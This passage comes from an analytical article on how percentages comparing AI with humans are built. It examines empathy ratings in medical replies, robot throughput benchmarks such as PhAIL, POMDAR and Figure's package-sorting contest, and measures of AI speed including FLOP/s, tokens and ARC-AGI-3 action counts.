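| All 13 pooled studies | 0.87 | 73% |
| Doctors answering strangers on an online forum | 1.91 | 91% |
| Licensed mental health professionals answering online questions | 0.97 | 75% |
| Clinicians answering their own patients, internal medicine | 0.48 | 63% |
| Neurologists, rated on a validated empathy scale | 0.15 | 54% |
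| Dermatologists answering their own patients | −0.99 | 24% |

The pooled 73% therefore averages very different situations. AI's largest advantage in the table is over doctors answering strangers for free. Only two of the 15 studies involved clinicians replying to their own patients with access to those patients' records, and AI did worse than the pooled average in both. The only study that used a validated questionnaire rather than an improvised rating found almost no difference, although it used GPT-3.5 and only four patient emails.

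The comparison with mental health professionals comes closest to testing AI against experts in emotional support. A psychology undergraduate and a psychologist in training rated the replies, so the ratings reflect which ones those two found more empathic.

Length also affects the ratings. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not. Clinicians write short messages partly because they have many to answer. A comparison of which replies patients prefer can reasonably count the extra length in AI's favour, but a shorter reply is weak evidence that a clinician understands feelings less well.

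These studies can also produce very large percentages. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) cites the online forum study, in which raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathic and 4.6% of the doctors', putting the chatbot at 980% of the human level. In another study it cites, GPT-4 averaged 4.18 on a five-point scale and the human replies 2.70, or 155%. Numbering that scale from 0 to 4 would raise the ratio to 187% but leave the win rate unchanged, as with the purchase-intent ratings of product ideas.

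Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found an AI advantage of 1.02 standard deviations, similar to the earlier review's result. The two reviews share several studies, including the forum study, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

### When people know that AI wrote the reply

Almost none of these raters knew which replies came from AI. Real patients often would, because standards for using AI in health care call for disclosure. Howcroft and colleagues cite research by Perry and colleagues on online emotional-support chats, in which users rated AI-assisted replies as more empathic than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once they learned that AI was involved. Labels can also sway people who judge stories, but with empathy the effect is part of what we want to measure, since feeling understood may depend on who the reply comes from.

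To separate the effect of the words from that of the label, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused the chatbot and doctor replies from the forum study and varied whether people believed that a chatbot or a doctor had written them. This produces four averages. The ratings in this example of the design are invented:

| | Reader believes a doctor wrote it | Reader believes a chatbot wrote it |
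|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Doctor's reply | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The chatbot's words score higher than the doctor's under either label. With truthful labels, however, the doctor scores higher, 3.6 to 3.4. The claim that AI is more empathic than doctors would therefore be true of the text but not of the experience, and a percentage should specify which it describes.

### Longer conversations, voice and real outcomes

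Howcroft and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed mostly assessed one-off exchanges rather than longer relationships, and that none compared a voice-enabled chatbot with a clinician. In one study, software transcribed what patients said at a hospital reception desk and converted the replies to speech, but the raters saw only a transcript, so they could not judge tone, pauses or timing. Telephone consultations, which Howcroft and colleagues put at 26% of appointments with general practitioners, would be a natural place to test voice systems.

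Evidence on outcomes is thinner than evidence on ratings. Richter and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2025 and included ten, none of which was a randomised trial or directly assessed long-term trust. In one of them, GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language, and patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 while consultations took 70% less time. This result concerns clear explanation, which can help a patient whether or not it feels empathic.

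### A fair comparison with trained counsellors

A claim such as "AI is 80% as good as a counsellor at emotional support" needs a trial in which both do the job. One version could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit adults with mild or moderate anxiety and match them on severity, age and previous treatment.
2. They randomly assign the matched clients to a qualified counsellor, an AI system or a waiting list. Clients in the first two groups have six weekly sessions by text, with the same session length and similar delays between messages.
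3. Clients agree beforehand not to know whether they are talking to a person or an AI until the trial ends, and then guess. If nearly all guess correctly, the blinding has failed.
4. A fourth group knows from the start that its counsellor is an AI, which measures the effect of disclosure.
5. Clients rate empathy on a validated scale after each session. Assessors who do not know the groups measure anxiety before the trial, at the end and three months later, and record who dropped out.
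6. A clinician monitors every conversation for danger to the client. If the clinician has to step in, the session counts as a failure for whoever was running it, because otherwise the result would partly reflect the clinician's skill.

The waiting list is the baseline, since many people improve without help. Suppose anxiety falls by 8 points with counsellors, 6 with the AI and 3 on the waiting list. The drop with the AI is 75% of the drop with counsellors, but after subtracting the baseline, the AI provides (6 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 60% of the benefit of counselling. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 6 points, the estimate from a trial with 50 clients per group could fall anywhere from roughly 20% to 100%. With 200 per group, the range would be about 40% to 80%.

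These ranges assume that all counsellors are equally good. If four counsellors treated all 200 clients in their group, the trial would compare the AI with only four people, however many clients took part. Forty counsellors with five clients each would give a much better estimate of what trained counsellors achieve and show how many of them the AI outperformed.

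## Physical skill: robots against human hands

Much physical work is easier to score than a story or a reply to someone in distress. An observer can check whether a package is on the belt with its barcode facing down. Packages per hour form a ratio scale, so a robot's throughput as a percentage of a person's has a clear meaning.

The figures that researchers and companies published in 2026 put robots at 5% to 98.5% of human performance. Most of that range comes from differences in the task, the human baseline, and how each test counted failures, breaks and remote control.

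### PhAIL: picking orders with a robot arm

PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) tests AI software that controls a robot arm. Positronic Robotics launched it at the end of March 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and the company's founder published the full method in May in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026). The arm has a two-fingered gripper and two cameras. It moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another, a common warehouse job.

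The benchmark compares four publicly available models that turn camera images into movements: OpenPI π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.6 from Nvidia, SmolVLA from Hugging Face, and a smaller model called the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT). All four learned the task from the same set of about 13 hours of recordings of people steering the arm by remote control. Each run allows 30 seconds per item. A computer picks which model runs next, and the operator who sets up the bins doesn't know which one it is.

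The human baseline comes from 396 runs in which a person steered the same arm. Arkhangelskiy turns the results into a percentage called Human-Relative Throughput:

1. Time every successful placement, starting from the previous one.
2. Count an item as never finished if the robot loses it outside the work area or drops it and doesn't recover it. The same applies to the item in progress when the operator has to stop the robot for safety.
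3. If time runs out, record only that the next item would have taken longer than the time spent on it so far. A method from medical research handles these cases in the same way as patients who are still alive when a study ends.
4. Calculate the average time per item, counting anything over 240 seconds as 240. Statisticians call this a restricted mean.
5. For each kind of object, divide the person's restricted mean by the robot's, then average the four results.

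Suppose a person steering the arm takes 10 seconds per item. A robot places eight of ten items in 40 seconds each and loses the other two. Its restricted mean is (8 × 40 + 2 × 240) / 10 = 80 seconds, so its Human-Relative Throughput is 10 / 80 = 12.5%. Ignoring the lost items would raise the score to 10 / 40 = 25%.

The 240-second cap is a choice that determines how much each failure counts against the robot. With a cap of 120 seconds, the same robot would have a restricted mean of 56 seconds and a score of 18%.

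These are the results in the May paper:

| Who or what controls the arm | Restricted mean time per item | Human-Relative Throughput | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10.5 seconds | 100% | |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 77.7 seconds | 13.8% | 12.2 to 15.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 seconds | 13.3% | 12.0 to 15.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 seconds | 10.5% | 9.2 to 13.2% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 seconds | 6.4% | 5.7 to 7.5% |

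The best models are about seven times slower than a person steering the same arm. No model exceeded 19% on any of the four objects.

Because of the cap, the score can't fall to zero. A robot that never placed an item would have a restricted mean of 240 seconds and score about 4% (10.5 / 240). SmolVLA's 6.4% is only about 2 points higher. Subtracting this floor, as a human-normalised score does, would leave SmolVLA with about 2% and OpenPI with about 10%.

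### How firm is the 14%?

Arkhangelskiy computed the confidence intervals by recalculating the scores 1,000 times, each time using runs drawn at random from the record with repeats allowed. The draws use whole runs because items in the same run share a starting layout and so are not independent. The intervals for OpenPI and GR00T overlap almost entirely, and Arkhangelskiy treats the two models as tied.

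This is unusually careful for robotics. The paper surveyed 13 recent publications on similar models, which typically use 10 to 20 runs per test. None reports confidence intervals or paired statistical tests. If a robot succeeds in 7 runs out of 10, its true success rate could be from about 40% to 89%.

The ranking of the models still depends on how the results are combined. OpenPI has the highest Human-Relative Throughput, but GR00T has a slightly lower average time over all items. A third measure is the chance that the model places a randomly chosen item faster than the person does, where 50% is parity. ACT ranks first on that measure with 13.4%, ahead of OpenPI with 10.0%, because it is more often quick, though it is also more often very slow.

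The intervals cover differences between runs, but they also leave out the effects of the operator's skill and the camera's position. A more practised person at the controls would lower every model's percentage. When the external camera stood on the opposite side from the bin the robot was emptying, one bin partly hid the other, and the share of items that GR00T moved fell from 58% to 36%. That drop is much larger than the gap between the leading models, and a person doing the job would hardly notice the change in camera position.

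All four objects appeared in the training recordings, so the 14% does not apply to unfamiliar objects. The models might do better with more tuning, since Arkhangelskiy trained each one with its developers' standard recipe and did not search for better settings.

### Own hands or remote control

The March launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, gives a much lower headline figure, with the best model running at 5% of human throughput. That percentage is relative to people moving the objects with their own hands, whereas the paper's is relative to people steering the robot.

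| Who or what moves the objects | Items per hour | Share of people's own hands | Share of people steering the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with their own hands | 1,331 | 100% | 403% |
| People steering the arm | 330 | 25% | 100% |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 64 | 5% | 19% |

The 5% is the product of the other two ratios. A person working through the robot arm keeps 25% of normal speed, and the AI reaches 19% of what that person achieves. The arm and its controls therefore account for roughly a factor of four, and the software for roughly a factor of five.

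OpenPI gets 19% of the steering baseline in the launch post and 13.8% in the paper. Much of the difference probably comes from how each handles failures. The paper counts 240 seconds for every lost item, while the launch post's items per hour mainly reflects the pace of successful placements. The paper also describes a larger set of training recordings than the launch post, so the two tests may not have used identical models.

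An engineer comparing two AI models should measure them against a person steering the robot arm, since this baseline cancels out the arm's limits. A warehouse manager should compare them with people using their own hands, because a model with a Human-Relative Throughput of 100% would match a person steering the arm but, at 330 items an hour, would work at a quarter of the speed of a worker standing at the bins.

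The manager would also need to count the human labour the robot requires. According to *Introducing PhAIL*, OpenPI needed a person to step in about every four minutes, during which it moves about four items. A worker could move those four items by hand in under 12 seconds. If each intervention takes longer than that, the robot uses more human time than it saves. Neither the 5% nor the 14% reflects this labour.

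### POMDAR: a dexterity score for robot hands

A two-fingered gripper can move a spoon but not use chopsticks. Engineers have built many robot hands with a more human shape but have had no standard way to compare them. Two such hands described in *Nature Communications* shared only one measurement, the space their fingers could reach. *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Liconti, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes a common test called POMDAR.

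Liconti and colleagues borrowed the idea from medicine. Therapists assess a patient's hands, for example after an injury, by setting standard tasks and measuring how long the patient takes, how many errors they make or how efficiently they move. Medical researchers also distinguish fine dexterity, which is coordinating the fingers around small objects, from gross dexterity, which involves the whole hand and arm. POMDAR covers both with 18 tasks based on published lists of the ways people grip and manipulate things. Twelve involve moving an object within the hand, such as working a pair of scissors or turning a screw, and six involve picking something up and moving it.

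Laboratories can print the whole apparatus on a 3D printer. In many of the tasks a frame guides the object, so that the hand can't get by with help from the arm or from gravity. In one set, the hand has to wiggle an object past a series of notches on a rod, and the correctness score is the share of notches it passes. In the picking tasks, a hand gets 0 if it doesn't lift the object, 0.5 if it lifts and then drops it, and 1 if it succeeds. The score for a task is:

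Score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Speed is the average time people took divided by the time the robot hand took. A hand that does everything correctly at human speed scores 1, and Liconti and colleagues call anything above 1 superhuman.

They describe the score as capturing throughput, but it overstates the throughput of a slow hand. A hand that makes no mistakes but takes five times as long as a person scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, although its throughput is only 20% of a person's.

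| A flawless hand that works at | POMDAR score | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1.00 | 100% |
| Half of human speed | 0.90 | 50% |
| A fifth of human speed | 0.84 | 20% |
| A tenth of human speed | 0.82 | 10% |

POMDAR adds correctness and speed together, and slowness can lower a score by at most 0.2, so a flawless hand never scores below 0.80. Throughput multiplies the share of correct work by speed, so a low value of either lowers it. If POMDAR weighted correctness and speed equally, a flawless hand working at a fifth of human speed would score 0.60.

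The researchers chose weights that keep the score from depending mainly on speed because robot hands still struggle to complete many of these tasks, and a score based mainly on speed would do little to show which design is better. The 0.84 is useful for ranking hands, but describing it as "84% of human dexterity" would badly mislead someone who planned to put the hand to work.

A human operator controlled the robot hand by wearing a motion-capture glove, and software copied the operator's finger movements to the hand about 25 times a second. Liconti and colleagues tested four versions of a hand called ORCA, with 5 to 16 independently moving joints. Scores generally rose with the number of joints, and going from two fingers to three helped more than going from three to five. The same hands scored lower when an Apple Vision Pro headset tracked the operator's fingers instead of the glove, because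 the headset's cameras could not always see the fingers.

A POMDAR score therefore describes a hand, a tracking system and an operator together, as the paper acknowledges. This problem doesn't arise in a clinic, because the patient's hand and the nervous system controlling it belong to the same person. PhAIL also uses remote control, but it divides the robot's score by that of a person steering the robot, whereas POMDAR treats the operator as part of the system under test.

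POMDAR's human baseline comes from only six people, who did each task three times with their own hands and without instructions on how to do it. The robot hand's operator got five practice attempts to find a good strategy before the 20 recorded ones. This difference probably makes the people a little slower than they could be and raises the robot's speed score, but speed has so little weight that it barely affects the total.

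### UBTech's 30 to 50%

Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the *Financial Times* in a January 2026 interview that the company's Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50% as productive as human workers, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. The Irish Times ran the story as *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*. UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027, which would require the robots to become 1.6 to 2.7 times as productive as they were in January 2026.

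Manufacturers rarely admit that their product does less than half the work of a person, which makes the number more believable. But Tam didn't describe a test, so we don't know which workers the company used for comparison, how it counted mistakes, or whether the range reflects different tasks, factories or days. The same gaps would make the 80% target hard to check.

The most important missing detail is whether "productive" means per hour or per day. If the Walker works at 40% of a person's pace for 20 hours a day, it does as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift (0.4 × 20 = 8). The robot would be at 40% of human level by the hour and 100% by the day. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, made a similar point about the target, telling the *Financial Times* that 80% of human efficiency might be enough for factories because robots take no breaks or holidays.

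The Walker S2 can change its own batteries, according to MERICS's *UBTech*, a short profile from a German research institute that studies China, so it could plausibly work continuously. But a person still has to change its hand when it switches tasks, and a fair productivity figure would include that person's time. There is also little evidence from factories. MERICS describes UBTech's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and concept tests, and Airbus, one of the buyers, told the *Financial Times* that its work with the robots was at "a very early concept testing phase". Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis called UBTech's targets "very ambitious" and said that most humanoid robots in China were in government-sponsored research centres.

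### Ten hours against an intern

In May 2026 the American company Figure AI held a ten-hour contest between its F.03 humanoid robots and an intern, Aimé Gérard. The job was to pick up each package from a conveyor belt, find the barcode and put the package back with the barcode facing down. Gérard sorted 12,924 packages and the robots sorted 12,732, according to the scores that the chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted (ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026)). The robots therefore reached 98.5% of Gérard's total.

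Adcock also gave average times of 2.79 seconds per package for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots. Dividing the full ten hours (36,000 seconds) by Gérard's 12,924 packages gives 2.79, so his average includes the time he spent away from the belt. California law entitled him to a meal break and paid rest breaks.

Rambler's *Роботы Figure AI работали без отдыха и проиграли людям в эффективности*, a Russian report that cites the magazine *Interesting Engineering*, lists the breaks as a 30-minute lunch and two 10-minute rests. That leaves 9 hours and 10 minutes of work, or 33,000 seconds. Over that time, Gérard averaged 2.55 seconds per package, and the robots worked at 90% of his pace. He also took a bathroom break, which would lower the figure to 89% if it added another ten minutes.

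The break times are less certain than the totals. Rambler describes a team of interns, while the other reports describe a single intern, and it gives slightly different totals of 12,926 and 12,757. The lower robot total fits Adcock's average of 2.83 seconds better.

The robots' total is also open to question, because three robots shared the work. Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* (2026) explains that in Figure's sorting livestreams one robot works while two stand at their chargers. Figure therefore had to build three machines to fill one place at the belt. Averaged over all three, each robot sorted 4,244 packages, or 33% of the intern's total.

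However, the robots can work at night. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three F.03 robots later sorted 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or about 1,248 an hour, 2% below their pace in the contest. At that rate, they would sort about 209,600 packages in a 168-hour week, or 69,900 per robot. Gérard would sort about 51,700 in a 40-hour week at his contest rate.

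| Comparison | Each side's packages | Robots as a share of the intern |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour totals | 12,732 against 12,924 | 98.5% |
| Per hour of actual work | 1,273 against 1,410 | 90% |
| Per robot, counting all three | 4,244 against 12,924 | 33% |
| Per robot and per person in a week | 69,900 against 51,700 | 135% |

The last row assumes that packages arrive all day and night and that the intern could repeat his performance four times a week. He probably couldn't, since he ended the contest with blisters and a forearm he described as broken.

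### Errors, supervision and the choice of task

All four rows count packages without subtracting mistakes. heise online reports that a robot sometimes dropped a package or failed to place it properly on the belt during the long run. The roboticist Ayanna Howard, watching an earlier 24-hour livestream, saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the conveyor (Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*). The scores Adcock posted don't include error rates for the robots or the intern. If the robots got 5% wrong and the intern got everything right, the 98.5% would fall to 93.6%. If the intern made more errors than the robots as he tired, the percentage could rise.

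TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some people were not convinced the first livestream was fully genuine. Figure says its robots worked autonomously. Whether they did matters because a robot steered by a person can perform far better than one controlled by AI. In PhAIL's results, people steering the arm moved five times as many items an hour as the best model. An independent observer with access to the robots' control systems could settle the question.

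The human baseline is one person on one day. Gérard normally works on visualisations and, according to Spider's Web, had no training before working at the belt. A professional package sorter might be faster, or might choose a slower pace that doesn't cause blisters. To compare the robots with warehouse workers, Figure would need to time several workers over ordinary shifts, preferably in a warehouse it doesn't own.

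Figure also chose the task. Turning a package over is repetitive, the belt brings the packages to the robot, and a mistake rarely ruins anything. Howard pointed out that this is only a small part of package sorting and leaves out the exceptions that people in a real logistics centre handle. The 98.5% is a reasonable estimate of how fast F.03 robots turn packages over, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

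### How all these numbers can be true

The 5% and 14% results come from publicly available models trained on 13 hours or less of recordings. Figure's robots ran Figure's own software on a task the company had been practising for some time, and the UBTech estimate covers a few factory jobs that suit its robot. Other robots show a similar spread. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked at 14 kinds of task in industry, homes and navigation. They found that robots typically work at 10 to 33% of human speed (3 to 10 times slower), though some are much faster or slower than that.

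| Robot and task | Speed compared with a person | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading heavy boxes | Apparently faster | Over 99% |
| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and storing warehouse items | Close to 100% | Over 99% |
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | About 60% | 99.4% |
| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages in an earlier demonstration | About 25% | About 95% |
| Physical Intelligence, opening a lock with a key | About 20% | About 52% on average over a set of similar tasks |
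| Loki Robotics, taking out rubbish | About 10% | Needed remote help with unusual cases |
| Physical Intelligence, folding an inside-out T-shirt | About 5% | Not given |

PhAIL's 14% is within the typical range, while its 5% is below that range, partly because the arm itself is slow. UBTech's 30 to 50% is at the top of the range or just above it. Figure's 98.5% is close to the results for warehouse machines, which, like Figure's robot, do one simple job in a place designed for them.

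Many of the speeds in the table are rough. Rivière and Denain had to estimate some of them from companies' own videos, and some of those videos run at varying speeds. The figure of over 99% reliability for warehouse robots comes from interviews with roboticists.

In Figure's earlier, hour-long demonstration, its robot took about four times as long as an average worker, and by May 2026 its successor nearly matched the intern. The robots have probably become much faster, but the tasks and baselines also changed. In the earlier test the robot had to treat plastic packages differently from cardboard ones, spread them so that a scanner could read the barcode, and move them between belts. An untrained intern may well be slower than an average worker, too. Without the same people and packages in both tests, we can't tell how much of the rise from 25% to 98.5% comes from better robots.

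Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle to using robots than transfer, which is whether a robot can handle objects, rooms and tasks it did not train on. A slow robot can work through the night, and someone who is out all day may not care whether the laundry takes 30 minutes or three hours. Most demonstrations don't test transfer, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume it. Physical Intelligence's robot turned the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock.

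The percentage of tasks robots have completed can hide how unreliably they do them. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key, and expected the hardest ones to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. That is 73% of the list, counting a task as completed if it has worked on camera. But the average success rate on those tasks was about 52%, and Holson warned that a robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, changes that would not stop a person who can already do the task.

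Newer claims still lack a human baseline. In September 2026 Figure reported a sixfold jump in its robots' success at chores, one month into a programme that pays people to film themselves doing housework (Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*). A sixfold rise could be from 2% to 12%, which would leave the robots nearly useless, or from 15% to 90%, which would make them close to practical. To express either result as a share of human performance, Figure would also have to time people on the same chores, in homes new to the robots.

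## Speed and efficiency: seconds, tokens and actions

Packages per hour is a fair way to compare a robot with a worker, because both do the same thing to the same packages. A claim that an AI "thinks 100 times faster than a person" is harder to check, because "faster" can refer to four different quantities:

- Hardware speed: the operations a chip performs per second, set against an estimate of the brain's computation.
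- Text speed: the words a model produces per second.
- Time to a correct result: how long the work takes, including checking and failed attempts.
- Attempts or actions: how many tries or moves come before success, however long each one takes.

The same AI can be far ahead of people on one of these measures and behind on another. The speed component of the AGI score covers simple tasks such as reading and arithmetic but does not count attempts.

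### Operations per second

Chip makers measure speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the chip used in TasteVal, performs about 10¹⁵ a second at a precision common in AI work.

The brain comes with no such specification. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a machine would need to do what a brain does. One method counts the signals between brain cells:

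1. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which cells signal to each other.
2. Each synapse passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
3. Imitating the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 operations, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a machine to match the brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance it would need more than 10²¹.

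| If matching a brain takes | One H100 has |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10,000% of a brain's computation |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100% |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1% |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 0.0001% |

We know the chip's speed to within a factor of a few, depending on how much of its peak a program can use, so almost all of the spread comes from the brain estimates. A headline about a data centre with "the power of a million brains" could therefore mean 10,000 brains or 100 million, even using only the first method's range. Carlsmith's estimates also assume the right software, which may be very hard to write, so a chip with 100% of a brain's computation won't necessarily have a brain's abilities.

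### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) used people's behavior, rather than the activity of their cells, to estimate how fast they process information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fast typist presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found rates of the same order of magnitude in activities as different as video games and memory contests, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

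By the same arithmetic, a model that writes 100 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word, about four characters on average) produces about 400 bits a second, or 40 times the typist's rate. But *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) puts ordinary speech in 17 languages at about 39 bits a second, which would cut the model's lead to about 10 times. Part of the difference between the two human rates arises because Coupé, Oh and colleagues predicted each syllable from the one before it, whereas the figure of one bit per character for English assumes a reader who uses much more of the preceding text and is therefore surprised less often.

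The 10-bit figure also excludes much of what the brain does, such as keeping a person upright while typing. So "the speed of the brain" can be 10 bits a second, a billion bits a second or 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an AI-to-brain ratio depends on which figure its author chose.

### Words per minute

Text rates are much easier to measure. A hundred tokens a second is an ordinary speed for a large commercial model, and some systems on specialised chips exceed 1,000. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 100 tokens a second is 4,500 words a minute. The human typing figures below come from a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers by Dhakal and colleagues. The other human figures come from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which pooled 190 studies.

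| Human activity | Words per minute | Model's speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 87 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 25 |
| Silent reading of non-fiction | 238 | 19 |

People read silently at about five tokens a second, so generating text faster than that doesn't help someone who reads it as it appears. Extra speed does help with the long chains of reasoning that reasoning models often write before they answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-word answer at 100 tokens a second, the user waits 204 seconds for the complete answer, which works out to 88 words a minute, slower than people read aloud.

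More text can be a sign of worse work. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 Sol model with two different setups on a set of puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that scores AI by how few moves it needs. The setup that produced a sixth as many tokens scored almost three times as high.

### Time to a correct result

Most users care about how long it takes to get something they can use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that a self-driving car has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly, and that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. The proposal leaves speed out of its ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections.

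A model's measured time should also include failed attempts and checking. Suppose a model takes 2 minutes per attempt at fixing a bug and succeeds 20% of the time. It needs five attempts on average, which take 10 minutes before checking. A programmer would take 45 minutes.

- If an automatic test checks each attempt instantly, the average time is 2 / 0.2 = 10 minutes, and the model is 4.5 times as fast as the programmer.
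- If a person has to spend 10 minutes checking each attempt, the average is (2 + 10) / 0.2 = 60 minutes, and the model is slower than the programmer.

The model's output is the same in both cases. On GDPval, checking and redoing GPT-5's work would have used up most of the time it saved. The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a model that makes the same mistake every time could keep failing indefinitely.

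### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Speed ratios are even harder to interpret when many copies of a model work at once. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

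The prize had stood for 26 years, about 2,600 times as long as the 88 hours the work took. The 10,000 agents ran for a total of 880,000 agent-hours, equal to about 100 years of continuous running by one agent. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in the same time.

Nobody recorded how many hours mathematicians had spent on the problem, so there is no human total to compare with the agents' 440 person-years. If 20 mathematicians had given it half their working time since 2000, they would have spent 260 person-years, and 100 would have spent 1,300. Either way, the mathematicians had not finished, but the agents started with all of the mathematicians' published work. The starting point is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

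The 100 years are not a reliable estimate of how long a single agent would need, either. Many of the 10,000 agents may have duplicated each other's work or followed dead ends that one agent with a good memory would have avoided. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. If only one agent could usefully work for 44 of the 88 hours, the total would be 44 + 44 × 10,000 = 440,044 agent-hours, or about 50 years for one agent. Even a million agents would then need more than 44 hours.

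Elapsed time depends on the model and on how many agents the budget allows. A useful report would give the elapsed time, the number of agents and the total cost. The claim that "AI proves theorems 2,600 times faster than people" uses only the elapsed time and compares it with a human figure that nobody measured.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

Counting actions avoids the problems of hardware and clock time. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, used this approach in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and measures it by the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen.

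Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no instructions about the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction.

An action is a move sent to the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning, running code and retries inside the AI system don't count as actions, so a model can think for an hour before each move without losing points. The score therefore measures how much a player learns from each move, and a slow model can outscore a fast one.

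The human baseline comes from members of the public, about ten per game, at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game, with a hard limit of 30 minutes. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the upper median, which is the third-best result when four or five people completed the level.

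The baseline was originally the second-best player's performance, but it changed in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. One lucky person could therefore set a standard that good reasoning could not reach. The change, together with a higher cap on each level's score, raised scores for people and AI by about half a percentage point.

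### From moves to a percentage

The Foundation calls the result Relative Human Action Efficiency. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took, the level's score is:

Level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline has a ratio of 0.5 and scores 25%. The Foundation squares the ratio because it thought a score of 50% for twice as many actions would be too generous. The cap of 1.15 prevents a single shortcut that people missed from dominating the result.

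Each level's weight is its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. The game score is the weighted average, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. The final score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
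| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 | 1.20, capped at 1.15 | 132% | 3.97 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 56% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 64% | 3.20 |
| 6 | 50 | Not completed | | 0% | 0 |

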